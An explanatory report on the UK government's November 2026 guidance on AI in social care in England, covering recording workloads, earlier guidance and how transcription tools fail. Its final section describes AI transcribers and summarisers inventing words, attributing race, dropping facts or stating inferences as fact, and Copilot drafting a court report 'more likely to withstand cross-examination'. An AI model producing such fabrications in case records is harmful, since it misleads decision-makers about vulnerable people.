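# The UK government's 2026 guidance on using AI in social care in England

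## What is social care in England, and why does it involve so much paperwork?

Social care in England is help and protection for children and families, and support with daily life for disabled, ill or older adults. Local councils arrange most of it. It is separate from the National Health Service and often not free for adults, because councils apply a means test. Li and Hussein (2026) note in *Understanding the adult social care market in England* that fewer than half of requests for state-funded care result in any public funding. On 20 November 2026 the government published guidance on using artificial intelligence in social care (the November guidance), and presented it as a way to cut paperwork and free time for care. How far it can do so depends on what the paperwork is for and where it comes from.

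### Who does the work

Councils have the main legal duties. The Care Act 2014 requires them to assess any adult who appears to need care and support, and the Children Act 1989 requires them to look into suspected harm to children. Social workers and occupational therapists do most of this work. Social workers must register with the regulator, Social Work England. Occupational therapists work out how a person can manage everyday tasks and what equipment or help they would need.

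Private companies and charities run most care homes, and most of the agencies that send workers into people's own homes to help them wash, dress and eat. The Care Quality Commission regulates these providers.

The Department for Education (DfE) makes policy for children's social care, and the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) makes it for adults' social care. Ofsted inspects councils' children's services, and the Care Quality Commission inspects their adults' services. Social workers, however, hold the same registration whether they work with children or adults. Research in Practice, a charity that works on evidence in social care, criticised the split between departments in its report for DfE, *National Workload Action Group* (2025). The report found that separate policymaking produced incoherent rules on matters such as agency staff, training and young people's move from children's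 to adults' services. It suggested that the two departments check every change in social work policy together before introducing it. A single document from both departments covering children and adults is therefore unusual.

Councils employ far more social workers for children and families than for adults. On 30 September 2025 they had the equivalent of 36,200 full-time child and family social workers, the most since the current series began in 2017, according to the Department for Education's *Children's social work workforce*. Agencies supplied another 5,400, and 6,000 posts were vacant, though agency staff were covering about three quarters of those. The average caseload was 15.2, down from 17.7 in 2017, but this figure doesn't account for how difficult the cases are. The Local Government Association's *Bring social work funding support in line with nursing and teaching* puts the number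 of council social workers for adults at 20,100, and the total for both groups at just over 56,000.

Adult social care as a whole is far larger, and most of it is outside the councils. It had about 1.6 million filled posts in 2024/25, according to the Care Provider Alliance's *The size and structure of the adult social care sector and workforce* (2025). Employers added another 22,000 filled posts the following year but still had about 96,000 vacancies on any given day, according to *Adult social care vacancy rate falls to lowest level in a decade* in the trade magazine Care Talk.

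### An adult's assessment

An adult's case usually starts with a referral, when a relative, a doctor, a hospital ward or the person in difficulty contacts the council. A member of staff then opens or updates a case record, the council's file of notes, assessments, plans and decisions about a person or family. If the adult appears to need care and support, the council must carry out a Care Act assessment, whatever the person's income. A practitioner talks to the person, and often to the family, about what the person can and cannot manage and how they want to live, and then writes this up.

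The council next compares the written assessment with national eligibility criteria. It must give the person a written record of the assessment and of its eligibility decision, with reasons. If it decides to meet the person's needs, it carries out a financial assessment to determine who pays, and draws up a care and support plan setting out what help the person will get. In later reviews, the council checks whether the plan still suits the person.

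In theory, that is perhaps five documents. *Time, the Written Record, and Professional Practice* (Lillis, Leedham and Twiner, 2020), a study of writing at five UK councils, found that the real number is much higher. One of its cases concerned David, an elderly man with dementia who had become aggressive towards his wife and his carers. In one week, his social worker visited three times and rang care homes, relatives and his doctor to try to find him a short stay somewhere. That week produced 18 case notes (entries that record each visit, call, letter and decision), a referral for short-term care and a covering note to the care home. The next six months added 37 more case notes, an assessment of needs and outcomes, an assessment of David's mental capacity, a request for a long-term placement, a support plan and a review.

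Other people will later read most of these documents. A manager who has to approve the cost of a placement will probably never meet David, and decides based on the assessment. The care home's staff start from the support plan. If the family object to the move, the capacity assessment becomes evidence, possibly before a judge. Written reasons for a decision also give a person something specific to challenge.

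### A child protection enquiry

For a child, the first document is again the record of a referral, perhaps from a teacher, a police officer or a neighbour. A manager decides whether to take it further and notes why. If the council has reasonable cause to suspect that the child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm, section 47 of the Children Act 1989 requires it to make enquiries. Council staff hold a strategy discussion with the police and health services and record what each of them knows and who will do what. The social worker then sees the child, talks to the parents, gathers information from the school and the family doctor, and writes an assessment.

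After the enquiry, the council may close the case, offer the family support, or call a child protection conference, a meeting of the family and the professionals who know them. The social worker writes a report for the conference, and someone takes minutes at the meeting. If those present conclude that the child is at continuing risk, they also draw up a child protection plan. Social workers document enquiries even when no conference follows, and only about a third of section 47 enquiries in 2023 led to one, according to Research in Practice.

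When a case does go further, the file grows quickly. Lillis and colleagues also followed a social worker whose caseload included three children in foster care after violence at home. Over eleven months, this one family's case had generated 145 case notes, along with plans, chronologies, a risk assessment, requests to the police and a statement for the court. In the week the researchers visited, the documents the social worker wrote for the case included ten more case notes, two assessments of the adults' parenting, three plans and another risk assessment.

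Managers depend on these documents because the computer system requires each stage to be finished before the next can start. In Mosaic, a case management system that many councils use, the social worker completes an assessment, asks a manager to review it, writes the plan, and asks for a review of that too. Courts read the statements and chronologies when they decide where children will live. Inspectors criticise councils for late or thin records, and when a child dies or is seriously injured, the quality of the records is often central to the inquiry that follows. The child may also ask to see the file as an adult and find that it holds the only account of why they left home.

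Case notes are important because social workers use them to justify the other documents and every decision. A mistake in the note of one visit can therefore end up in the assessment, the plan and the court statement.

### How much of the week goes on recording

In 2018 the British Association of Social Workers (BASW), a membership body, asked its members in England to describe an average week. According to BASW England's *80-20 Campaign* (2023), the 350 who completed the questionnaire reported working 45 hours, including 29 (65%) on a computer or paperwork and 11 face to face with children and families. The campaign is named after the claim that social workers spend close to 80% of their time on administration, a much higher share than the survey found. The survey is weak evidence because members chose whether to take part, answered from memory, and were not separated by job. One respondent,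 a team manager, warned that their answer was not a true picture of frontline work. Respondents also reported seven hours on the phone to families, which brings the total to 47, two more than they said they worked, so some of them presumably counted the same hour twice.

*The Future of Children's Social Care*, a 2022 study by the consultancy Newton and the County Councils Network, a group of councils, used a better method and found a lower figure. More than 100 children's social workers logged their time for a week, and researchers shadowed some of them, according to the trade magazine Community Care. The social workers spent half the week on administration, forms and other IT tasks, and 19% of it with families. Newton's list of activities has a separate entry for waiting for the recording system. The study estimated that cutting the administrative half to a quarter would free over 150,000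 hours a week across the 16,246 full-time-equivalent social workers who then held cases. That estimate is a quarter of a working week multiplied by the number of staff, and it is best read as an upper limit on the time that could reach families.

Lillis and colleagues studied social workers in adults' services as well as children's. Of the 60 who estimated how much of the working day they spent writing, 57 said half or more. Twenty-three social workers in the study also kept logs, for 16 days on average, and all but two logged more writing than they had estimated. For three social workers, the researchers went through the observed week hour by hour and marked each hour that included any writing. These hours made up between 68% and 95% of the official week. This measure shows how often writing is mixed in with other work rather than how long it takes, because an hour with only a two-minute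 email still counts as a full hour.

Half the week therefore seems a fair working figure for council social workers, though it may be low. But the three studies define the work differently (Lillis and colleagues counted everything from Post-it notes to a 14,000-word report on one child), and none covers staff in care homes or home care. Their headline figures also combine the job an AI transcription tool does, turning a recorded conversation into text and a draft, with emails, form-filling and searching old files.

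### Where the excess comes from

DfE set up the National Workload Action Group in January 2023 to find out what creates unnecessary work for child and family social workers. Its members came from councils, universities, unions and regulators, and people from 22 councils helped test its ideas. Research in Practice supported the group and wrote its final report, published in September 2025.

The group saw recording as more than bureaucracy. Writing up a visit provides evidence for an assessment, lets a family see later why the council acted, and makes the social worker think about what they saw. But a necessary task can become wasteful depending on how people do it, for example when a social worker spends ten minutes struggling with the system to file a case note, or includes detail that nobody will use. The group blamed this extra work on compliance requirements, unwieldy recording systems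 and the loss of administrative staff.

A companion report, Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025), divided the administrative burden into communication (emails, meetings, chasing other agencies), process (steps that the law or the organisation requires) and retrieval (finding what is already on file). These add to one another. For example, guidance asks for short, analytical case notes, but social workers often write long, descriptive ones that make important facts hard to find, so the next person spends longer looking for them.

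Software can plausibly help with typing and searching, but it is much harder to see how it would address some of the other causes. One is what the group called managerialism, the habit of putting process before purpose. A respondent to BASW England's survey described a team that banned visits on one day a month so that staff could catch up on online paperwork and improve the data figures. Another said nobody had observed them working with a family for five years, while managers regularly reviewed the paperwork. People who expect to be judged by their files have good reason to write long ones. Writing faster does not remove that reason, and it might even make the files longer.

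Cuts to support staff are another cause. Some teams in Cornwall lost more than 30% of their business support staff to budget cuts, and the paperwork passed to social workers, according to the Department for Education's *Supporting social workers with administration tasks*. Cornwall is trying AI tools in response. Demand also adds to the work. The group pointed to child poverty, poor housing, mental illness and cuts to early help for families, all of which lead more people to need the council's help. In adult social care, 52% of social workers surveyed by the Local Government Association in 2026 said that the needs in their caseloads were becoming more severe and complex.

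The group could not pursue all of this because DfE had placed IT systems, the inspection framework, caseload reduction and pay outside the group's remit, saying that other projects were dealing with them. Members could list inspection among the pressures on social workers, but could not redesign it. They also doubted that time saved on administration would automatically go to families, since rising demand could take it up, and they asked DfE to commission a proper evaluation of this.

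### Digital records in care homes and home care

Councils have kept their case records on large computer systems since the mid-2000s, and care providers followed later. Providers' digital social care records cover a person's daily care, such as meals, medicines and falls, which many homes used to record in paper folders. Four in five providers now use digital records, covering almost 90% of people who receive care, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), the press release for the November guidance. The remaining fifth must therefore be smaller on average. The government wants every provider to be fully digital by the end of this Parliament, and offers advice on choosing a system in the Department of Health and Social Care's *Digitising adult social care* (2026).

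The press release credits these records with "millions more caring hours" but gives no calculation, and councils' experience is a reason for some caution. A reader who qualified as a social worker before the Children Act commented under Community Care's article on the Newton study, recalling extensive administrative support and far more time with families. The reader wrote that councils cut that support when the computer systems arrived, and that the promised efficiency never came. This is one person's memory, but it is consistent with what councils told the Action Group about systems that add to the work.

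## What did the government publish in November 2026, and what does it say?

On 20 November 2026 DfE and DHSC published two documents. The main one is *AI in social care* (the November guidance). The other, *Using AI in social care: a quick guide for practitioners* (the quick guide), is a companion for staff who work directly with people. Both apply only to England and are non-statutory, meaning the departments did not issue them under a legal power requiring anyone to follow them.

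The Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), the web page that carries both documents, presents the guidance as the two departments' shared position on AI in social care. The guidance's stated purpose is to support safe adoption and use. The departments call it a foundation and expect to add resources and support, but they give no dates or topics.

Some groundwork for later guidance may already have been done, at least for adults' services. *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026) reports on interviews and a group session held in July and August with technology suppliers, councils and other organisations in the sector. Lacey works for the Social Care Institute for Excellence, a charity that advises on good practice. DHSC funded the work to track new uses and risks of AI and to inform "future guidance", which could mean the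 November document, the resources due to follow it, or both.

### Councils first, then everyone else

The departments wrote the guidance mainly for councils. Its principles "will also apply" to other organisations that provide social care and related services, which must include care homes and home care agencies. The departments do not say the same of the practical advice that comes with the principles. That could matter to a care home, which does not normally carry out Care Act assessments and may want advice on different software.

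In the press release, however, Alison McGovern, the minister for social care and mental health, said that the guidance would set out how "providers" can best adopt AI, and did not mention councils. Providers of adult care already had their own guide, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026), published in September.

### Four principles, and how firm they are

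According to the departments' press release, the November guidance contains key principles on governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight, alongside practical advice. In the usual sense of these terms, governance is how an organisation chooses, approves and monitors its tools, and accountability is about who answers when something goes wrong. Data protection is the lawful handling of personal information, which in a case record can include someone's health, their family relationships and allegations against them. Professional oversight means that a qualified person stays in charge of the work.

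The press release states the four principles so briefly that hardly anyone would object to them, and it doesn't specify who has to do what under any of them. A council needs to know, for example, whether a senior manager must approve a tool before a team tries it, and whether a social worker must check each draft against the recording or is only advised to. The choice of verb matters to a manager writing local rules because, in government guidance, "must" normally signals a legal duty, "should" a recommendation and "may" an option.

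The press release contains one "must", from Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker at DfE. (Each department has a chief social worker, who is its senior adviser on the profession.) "Organisations must take responsibility for governing, implementing and supporting its use," Trowler said. A remark in a press release creates no duty, but this one shows how Trowler would divide the work between practitioners, who keep their professional judgement, and employers, who have to provide the conditions in which they can use it. On that view, a council that buys an AI transcription tool and leaves each social worker to find out how to use it safely has not done its part.

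The departments also want the guidance to be a "single national reference point" that makes practice more consistent. But they say it will help councils and providers make informed decisions about adopting AI, which leaves the decisions with them. These aims conflict slightly, because two councils that read the same general principle can reasonably buy different tools and set different rules for checking the results. The guidance will reduce variation only where it is specific enough to rule out some of those choices and councils choose to follow it. The press release mentions no funding or list of approved products, either of which might have led councils to make more similar choices.

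The departments do not describe the quick guide separately, and the press release does not mention it. According to its title, it is for practitioners, who are also among the intended readers of the main guidance, along with leaders and sector organisations. A social worker with 15 cases will probably open the shorter document first, so what they learn may depend on how much of the main guidance it includes.

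### The uses that the departments promote

In its press release, the Department of Health and Social Care suggests using AI to transcribe and summarise case notes, translate, search long or complicated files, and find gaps in the support that someone receives. It also gives the example of Hey Geraldine, an assistant in Peterborough that answers staff questions using the knowledge of an experienced occupational therapist. The press release does not name any use that the guidance limits or rules out.

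Transcription and search would help with typing and with finding things in long files. The law and the council would still require the same number of documents, so the assessment, the plan and the manager's approval of each would remain.

Translation could mean putting a letter or care plan into a language the person reads, which fits the departments' hope that AI will make services easier to understand. It could also mean using translation to make sure staff understand what people need, as McGovern described. This second use carries more risk, because a mistranslated answer can affect the decision about what help the person gets.

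Identifying gaps in support is the use furthest from clerical work. It requires a view of what support the person should have, and forming that view is a large part of an assessment's purpose. A tool might usefully point out that nobody has followed up a referral made in March. Suggesting that a person needs more help at night, or failing to suggest it, is much closer to the judgement that both departments want to leave with practitioners. The press release lists this use in the same sentence as transcription, without noting any difference in risk.

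All of these are office tasks. The September guide for care providers covers a wider range of technology, including sensors and facial recognition used in managing pain.

### Cutting paperwork or using AI safely

The two official web pages published that day give different reasons for the guidance. The publication page mentions safe adoption and use but not paperwork or saving time. The press release mentions paperwork in its title, and one of its opening points is that AI "will slash administrative burden on staff and improve the quality of care". The next paragraph uses more cautious wording, describing what AI "can" do.

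The press release gives figures only for the first half of that promise, including a 63% cut in administrative time in a Swindon pilot and about 15 minutes saved each time someone used Hey Geraldine. The departments report no measure of whether care improved, and no results that they identify as coming from children's services. They say the Swindon tool particularly helped colleagues with visual impairments and those whose first language is not English.

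Both ministers argued that AI would save time, but McGovern made the stronger claim. She spoke of "endless paperwork" and said that AI could shift the focus "right back" to caring. Josh MacAlister, the minister for children and families, expected it to take away "some of the admin". He also said that no technology could replace the knowledge and skill of a brilliant social worker, and hoped that the time saved would be spent listening to children and working with families. The Swindon example doesn't fit that hope well, because part of the saving came from shorter assessment conversations, which are time spent with the person.

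Sarah McClinton, the chief social worker at DHSC, made much the same case as the ministers. McClinton said that less administration and easier access to information would free practitioners to help people live independent lives, and that the guidance would let the sector adopt AI safely and confidently. Trowler's statement, by contrast, does not mention administration or time. Trowler called the guidance "an important step towards" safe use, implying that more remains to be done, and added that no single profession, organisation or part of government could answer the questions about AI alone.

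Trowler's caution better fits a document that its publishers call a foundation. The publication page gives more support to working out first who will approve the tools, check their output and answer for mistakes than to buying tools quickly and counting the hours saved. A council that read only the press release might conclude that the government wants the second approach.

### First responses

Everyone quoted in the press release is a minister or a government adviser, so the chief social workers' support for the guidance is not independent. The departments included no comment from a council, a care provider, a union or anyone who uses services. The news site News Anyway used the official figures and quoted the same four people in its report on the launch.

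Some of the missing groups had discussed AI with officials earlier in the year. In May, around 400 social workers, educators, AI specialists and people with lived experience met in Birmingham for a summit on AI and the future of social work, according to Social Work England's *Exploring AI in social work practice* (2026). McClinton attended. The summit took place six months before publication, so it is not evidence of what attendees think of the finished guidance.

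News Anyway also overstated the government's claim by calling the document the first AI guidance for social care in England. The departments had claimed only that it was the first "cross-sector" guidance, covering children and adults together. DHSC had published its guide for adult care providers less than eight weeks before.

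## Was this the first such guidance, and why was it wanted?

The Department of Health and Social Care says it published the first "cross-sector" guidance. That is fair if it means the first from the government, for England, to cover both children and adults. It is not true of the UK as a whole, because Wales had a guide covering both in May 2025, eighteen months earlier. Social workers in England also had advice on AI from their professional association by then, though not from the government.

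### What already existed

The Department for Education's earliest guidance in this area was about software that councils develop for themselves. The department published *Develop and use data analytics tools in children's social care* on 19 April 2024, after working on it with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to its *Government response to the national workload action group report*. The guidance is for children's services teams and their data staff, who use such tools to analyse large amounts of data and draw conclusions that support decisions. Its most distinctive instruction is to complete an "ethics triage", a self-assessment of the project's risks, before development begins. The team then answers further questions at the end of each phase, and a scrutiny group of senior leaders, practitioners and technical experts reviews the answers. The five attached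 documents total 124 pages.

That suits a council with its own analysts. By spring 2025, however, councils were testing ready-made products such as Magic Notes and Microsoft Copilot, and social workers were using them. Their professional association, BASW, wrote a practice guide for them. Community Care's *First practice guidance for AI in social work warns of bias* described it as the first in England on the use in social work of generative AI, which produces new text or images in reply to an instruction. BASW advised social workers to keep taking their own notes during assessments and to watch for non-verbal cues. This is sensible, but a social worker who still takes notes saves less time. BASW also warned them not to put sensitive personal information into generic tools such as ChatGPT without the person's explicit and informed consent.

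BASW could advise social workers but could not set rules for councils. It asked employers and regulators for clear guidance, and called on the government to publish laws and policies on AI in public services "urgently". Luke Geoghegan, its head of policy and research, said there was no standard approach and that councils were at very different stages. BASW also wanted social workers to spend the time AI freed on relationships with families, and did not want that time to become a reason for larger caseloads or redundancies.

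A group at the University of Oxford had been working on the same gap in adult social care since February 2024. More than 70 individuals and organisations took part, including people who receive care, care workers, providers, technology companies and policymakers. *The responsible use of Generative AI in adult social care*, the group's April 2025 white paper, sets out what they agreed, including a definition of responsible use based on its effect on the person. AI should support, and not undermine, the values of care, such as independence, dignity, and choice and control. An accurate care plan drafted by AI could therefore fall short of the definition if the resident had no say in it.

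The collaboration also interviewed care workers. Many had not started using generative AI, mainly because they were unsure what the policies were and already had other systems. Others used ChatGPT or similar tools to write care plans and notes, especially if English was not their first language, and some people used AI to check the symptoms of those they cared for. The collaboration complained that the Care Quality Commission (CQC) had published no clear guidance on any of this. CQC's *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* has since set out the regulator's expectations, including that providers buy AI tools in line with regulatory standards and have clear ways to deal with any harm.

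Social Care Wales, which regulates and supports the country's social care workforce, published its *AI Guide for social care in Wales* (2025) a month after the white paper. The guide, produced by the consultancy CACI, is for frontline staff and managers in both children's and adults' services, and much of it consists of short lists of dos and don'ts. Under the guide, staff may use only AI tools that their employer has approved. In July 2026 Social Care Wales added an animation and posters for training sessions (*New resources to help you put our AI guide for social care into practice*).

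England's care providers also received guidance that summer from Digitising Social Care, a government programme that had gathered providers' views at three meetings. The Homecare Association announced it on 24 July in *New guidance on AI in care delivery* (2025). The guidance covered sensors, chatbots, facial recognition and data analytics.

The Department of Health and Social Care published the September guide for adult care providers on 29 September 2026. It covers nearly the same list as the earlier guidance, so it may be partly a revision. Its firmest instruction is that if a provider uses AI in care planning, a member of care staff must review the plan for accuracy. The department adds that there is little evidence yet that generative AI can write a truly personalised plan. The guide is less careful about sensors, saying that such a system can "think independently", much like a human,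 which is a poor description of software that detects a change in someone's breathing and sends an alert. For advice on responsible use, the department refers providers to the Oxford collaboration's work, so the government was relying on a voluntary group to fill a gap in its own guidance.

Scotland's document came six weeks before the September guide. In *Interim Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, McLaughlin, Dickie and Wallace (2026) wrote on 17 August to the chief executives of councils and health boards, among others. They signed for the Scottish Government, for COSLA, which represents Scottish councils, and for the councils' shared Digital Office. They covered health and social care together and promised a full framework later. They encouraged every organisation to have a multidisciplinary group responsible for identifying the risks and benefits of AI. They also asked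 managers to involve local trade union representatives as early as possible, and stated that AI on its own is not a way to reduce staff numbers.

Several Scottish councils were already using AI transcription tools in social work. For these tools, McLaughlin and colleagues recommended NHS England's recently updated guidance on using them in "health and care settings". English guidance on these tools therefore existed before November, although it came from the health service.

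### What was new in November

In England, a social worker could read BASW's guide, a care home manager could read the September guide, and a data analyst in children's services could read DfE's. The obvious gap was guidance for the people who run council social care and have to decide whether hundreds of staff should use a tool. Some councils wrote their own rules. Sutton Council, for example, added a chapter called *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Adult Social Care* (2026) to its procedures in May. It covers transcription, sensors, voice assistants and chatbots.

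The November guidance is mainly for councils and is the first on AI to carry both departments' names. This is useful to a council that wants to buy one transcription tool for all its social workers without following separate advice for children's and adults' services.

The four principles in the press release are much less new, since each has an earlier counterpart. Scotland's oversight groups are a form of governance. The Welsh guide has a section on accountability, BASW had warned about personal data, and the September guide requires a member of staff to check each care plan. A council that had read all of these would already have seen the main ideas, but would have had to work out which of them applied to it.

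### Which tools may staff use?

The Welsh and Scottish documents differ most clearly from each other on the practical question of which tools staff may use.

In Wales, the rule about approved tools is short and clear for care workers. Social Care Wales is especially firm that staff must never use free or public tools for personal information without approval. It also tells staff who dictate notes to use a work phone rather than their own. Its rule that staff should avoid AI tools that can't explain their sources or reasoning is harder to follow. A chatbot can generate a plausible explanation for almost any answer, so this rule may not exclude many tools.

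McLaughlin and colleagues were writing to chief executives, so they give frontline staff no equivalent rule. They ask each organisation to make clear who is responsible for AI risks, and point to a draft policy for Scottish councils. Under that policy, a data ethics board would review, approve and monitor AI projects, and would include members of the public where possible. A social worker in Scotland would therefore have to find out what their council had decided.

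England's approach is closer to Scotland's, at least as the departments describe it, because the November guidance leaves decisions about adopting AI to councils and providers. The Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) press release includes no rule on public chatbots. In the September guide, DHSC requires care organisations to keep their use of AI in care planning within data protection law. This rules out some uses of public tools, but managers have to work out which ones.

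So all three countries leave the choice of tool to the employer. The advantage of the Welsh rule is that a worker can apply it without knowing any data protection law. But it leaves the difficult decision to whoever gives the approval, and in a small care home that may be a manager with no more technical knowledge than the staff.

### Who wanted national guidance, and why

*Clear the fog* (Lobont, 2026), a March 2026 blog post for the Nuffield Trust, a health and social care think tank, discussed the difficulty of choosing AI tools, among other problems. Most care providers are small and have no back-office staff to compare products properly, so they risk buying tools that are unsafe, useless or too expensive. The councils that commission their services are often no better placed to advise them. Lobont suggested national guidance or supplier registers to help providers find suitable tools,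 and noted that the medicines and medical devices regulator had begun developing something similar for AI medical devices.

Lobont also worried about inequality. Providers in wealthier areas have more residents who pay their own fees, so they can more easily afford the best products and use them well. If those products improve care, people in poorer areas will fall further behind. Guidance would only partly help, because it can make products easier to choose but not cheaper. Lobont's article is an argument, not a study, and it describes the evidence on AI in social care as piecemeal. The Nuffield Trust doesn't represent suppliers or care providers, but it is a research organisation, so in calling for more data it is also calling for more of the kind of work it does.

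A week later, on 9 March, the Department for Education (DfE) asked for evidence itself in *AI and Technology in Children's Social Care* (2026), admitting that it had "limited information" on how councils were using AI in practice. It put 23 questions to councils and other organisations that provide frontline children's services. DfE sensibly asked which tools organisations had piloted and then dropped, and why, since success stories would leave these out. It asked what staff and money the tools had required, whether anyone had evaluated them, and whether the organisation itself, an outsider or the supplier had done the evaluation. It also asked what councils wanted from central government to help them use AI safely.

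The call closed on 1 May, and DfE promised to publish the results and its response in summer 2026. In June, its GOV.UK page, *AI and other digital technology in children's social care* (2026), still showed no response. Neither the press release nor the publication page for the November guidance mentions the call for evidence, so it is unclear how much the answers influenced the guidance. The timing suggests that DfE was still learning basic facts about AI in children's services less than seven months before it published national guidance on the subject.

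DfE had other sources. The regulator, Social Work England, had commissioned research on AI in social work in spring 2025, and DHSC was funding the interviews on adults' services that Lacey reported. But the National Workload Action Group, which DfE had asked to make case recording a priority, produced no resources specifically on AI. Research in Practice explained in September 2025 that the technology was moving too quickly. Such rapid change makes guidance hard to write, but social workers were already using the tools without any.

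The technology trade association techUK was among the organisations that answered DfE's call. Its members sell case management systems, AI tools and data platforms to councils. It told DfE that the technology for children's services mostly exists already, and that the barriers to using it are "structural, cultural, and regulatory". It asked for clear, practical guidance on data sharing and acceptable uses of AI, along with more skilled council buyers and money for regional trials.

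One would expect suppliers to say this, because if the products are ready and the obstacles are on the buyers' side, the remedy is to help councils buy. techUK also described summarising case records and transcribing meetings as "low-risk" tasks, which is hard to reconcile with BASW's warnings about invented facts and missed context. Still, the two organisations wanted some of the same things. Both had reason to ask the government to say what was acceptable, since unclear rules make sales difficult for suppliers and leave social workers exposed. techUK also acknowledged the need to manage bias and evaluate results.

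Care providers made a similar complaint in October 2026, in a report from Care England, a charity that represents them. *Care leaders lack regulatory clarity around AI governance, research finds* (Lepone, 2026) described Care England's survey of 26 care leaders. Most used AI daily and felt somewhat or very confident with it, despite little formal training. They consistently said that the greatest obstacle to adopting AI successfully was the lack of clarity about governance requirements. Many had written their own policies, and they felt they had little support from regulators and commissioners. They also said that checking AI output for errors, bias and omissions was a new administrative burden.

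Twenty-six people are too few to represent England's care providers, and they were probably more interested in AI than most. Most of the leaders in this survey were using AI every day, whereas DHSC says in the September guide that many providers have yet to introduce it. The survey is therefore better evidence of what troubles early users than of how common those troubles are. It also can't show whether the September guide helped, because the results were published six days after it.

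The research was also not entirely independent of earlier calls for guidance. Care England carried it out with Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, the software company Serene Care and the Digital Care Hub, which hosts the Oxford collaboration's resources. The collaboration had been saying since 2024 that official guidance was lacking. Its members may well have been right, and BASW, which was outside the group, said much the same.

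The groups that wanted guidance wanted different things from it. In its report, Care England asked for a more supportive relationship with regulators and for money for training, while techUK wanted councils to buy with more confidence. BASW wanted limits on how employers use the time that AI saves. People who receive care had helped write the Oxford collaboration's guidance, but DfE addressed its call for evidence to councils and service providers, not to families.

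## How do the tools work, and what errors do they make?

An AI transcription tool goes through several steps to turn a conversation into a draft, though techUK treated transcribing meetings and summarising case records as single tasks when it called them "low-risk". A different kind of mistake can enter at each step. Some are obvious on the page, but others read like good professional writing, and only someone who was in the room could tell that they are wrong.

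Most research on AI in social work so far is about transcription, rather than the other uses the Department of Health and Social Care promotes (translation, search and finding gaps in support).

### From a home visit to a case record

Dozens of English councils are piloting tools that record and transcribe an assessment, then summarise it in a standard template, as Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026) report in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*. A phone or laptop first records the conversation. Speech recognition software turns the sound into text, and another program detects when the speaker changes. A large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to generate text in response to instructions, then drafts a case note or assessment from the transcript under the template's headings. The practitioner checks and corrects the draft, a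 step known as human review, and files it in the case record. Some products combine two of these steps.

An invented visit shows where errors can enter. A social worker visits Mr Hall, who is 81 and lives with his daughter Julie, for a Care Act assessment. Her phone is recording on the kitchen table. Mr Hall tells her he can't manage the stairs alone and doesn't want strangers washing him. Julie, filling the kettle, says she hardly sleeps because she gets up to him three times a night, and that he left a pan on the hob last month. When Mr Hall stands up, he grips the table and winces. At the front door, after the social worker has stopped the recording, Julie says she can't go on like this much longer.

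The recording already lacks two of the most important facts of the visit, because the wince made no sound and Julie's last remark came too late to be recorded. The tool cannot recover them later, and its draft will not show that anything is missing. The social worker will add them only if she remembers them or followed BASW's advice to keep taking notes.

Speech recognition software works out the most likely words for a stretch of sound. It may turn the name of a medicine into nonsense, which a reader will probably notice. But "can" and "can't" sound similar in quick speech, so Mr Hall's "I can't manage the stairs alone" could come out as "I can manage the stairs alone". Many people of 81 would say that, so the social worker would have to remember his actual words or play that part again to catch the mistake.

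This kind of software can also produce words that nobody spoke. In 2024 researchers found that OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, did so in 1.4% of the transcriptions they tested, according to DailyAI's *AI transcription tools generate harmful hallucinations* (2024). It happened more often when the speaker had aphasia, a difficulty with language that often follows a stroke. In one example from Fortune (2024), a speaker mentioned two other girls and one lady, and Whisper added that they were Black. In another, it invented a medicine called "hyperactivated antibiotics". The researchers judged nearly 40% of the inventions harmful or concerning.

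Those figures are too old to apply to current products, but they show that a hallucination, a statement with no basis in the recording, can enter the transcript before the language model drafts anything. A social worker who checked the summary against the transcript would then miss the error, because it would appear in both.

Software separates speakers by grouping stretches of speech by the sound of the voice, which is harder when people talk over each other in a noisy kitchen. If the software attributes Julie's remark about sleep to her father, the record will describe an old man with insomnia instead of an exhausted carer, and the council may overlook the help Julie needs. The social worker could spot this error fairly easily in a transcript with a name beside every line. In a summary without those names, she would have to stop and consider who had made the remark.

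The language model can introduce the widest range of errors because it writes new sentences. It might reduce Julie's broken nights to "Julie supports her father at home". This omission is hard to notice because the sentence is true. If the template has a heading for medication but nobody discussed it, the model might write that Mr Hall takes his tablets without help. The social worker has a good chance of catching this invention if she reads every line.

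It might also record Mr Hall's wish not to have strangers wash him as "refuses personal care", which makes him look difficult to a manager who has never met him. It might write that his memory is declining when Julie only described one pan on the hob. The draft would then present an inference as a fact, without showing who made it. The social worker may well have made the same inference, so she could leave the sentence in without asking whether anyone has assessed his memory.

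Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services at Dumfries and Galloway Council, compared the Magic Notes tool to a Dictaphone with a typist and said the council does not ask it to analyse data. He was speaking in February 2026 at *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar held by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care. The comparison fits a transcript much better than a summary, because a typist types everything, while a summary has to leave out most of an hour's talk. The council also gets a list of actions from the tool after supervision meetings, and picking those out of a conversation is a form of analysis.

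Human review then depends on the social worker's memory and on how much time she has, and it can fail badly. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence* (2026), a law firm's account of a Family Court judgment, describes an independent social worker who wrote expert reports in a case about three children in Cornwall. She used Microsoft Copilot to generate one entire report from her notes, in a tone and language very different from her own. Two of her later reports still contained Copilot's comments on the drafting, including a comment that one version was shorter and more likely to withstand cross-examination. Those comments were very easy to notice, so a reviewer who misses them will probably also miss smaller errors, such as "can" in place of "can't".

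Once the social worker files the draft, other people start to rely on it. Morgan's staff must edit every note before they copy it into the council's case management system, and their managers check that records are personal to the family and do not look as though AI wrote them. Managers can catch generic writing this way, but the manager in Mr Hall's case was not in the kitchen and cannot know what he said about the stairs. If the council has deleted the recording by then, nobody can check his words, and the mistake can pass into his support plan.

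### What social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent body that researches how AI affects society, published *Scribe and prejudice?* on 12 February 2026. Its researchers interviewed people across 17 councils in England and Scotland from spring to autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), which advises people on social care law. They coded the interviews by theme, as the law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026) explains, and drew five main findings.

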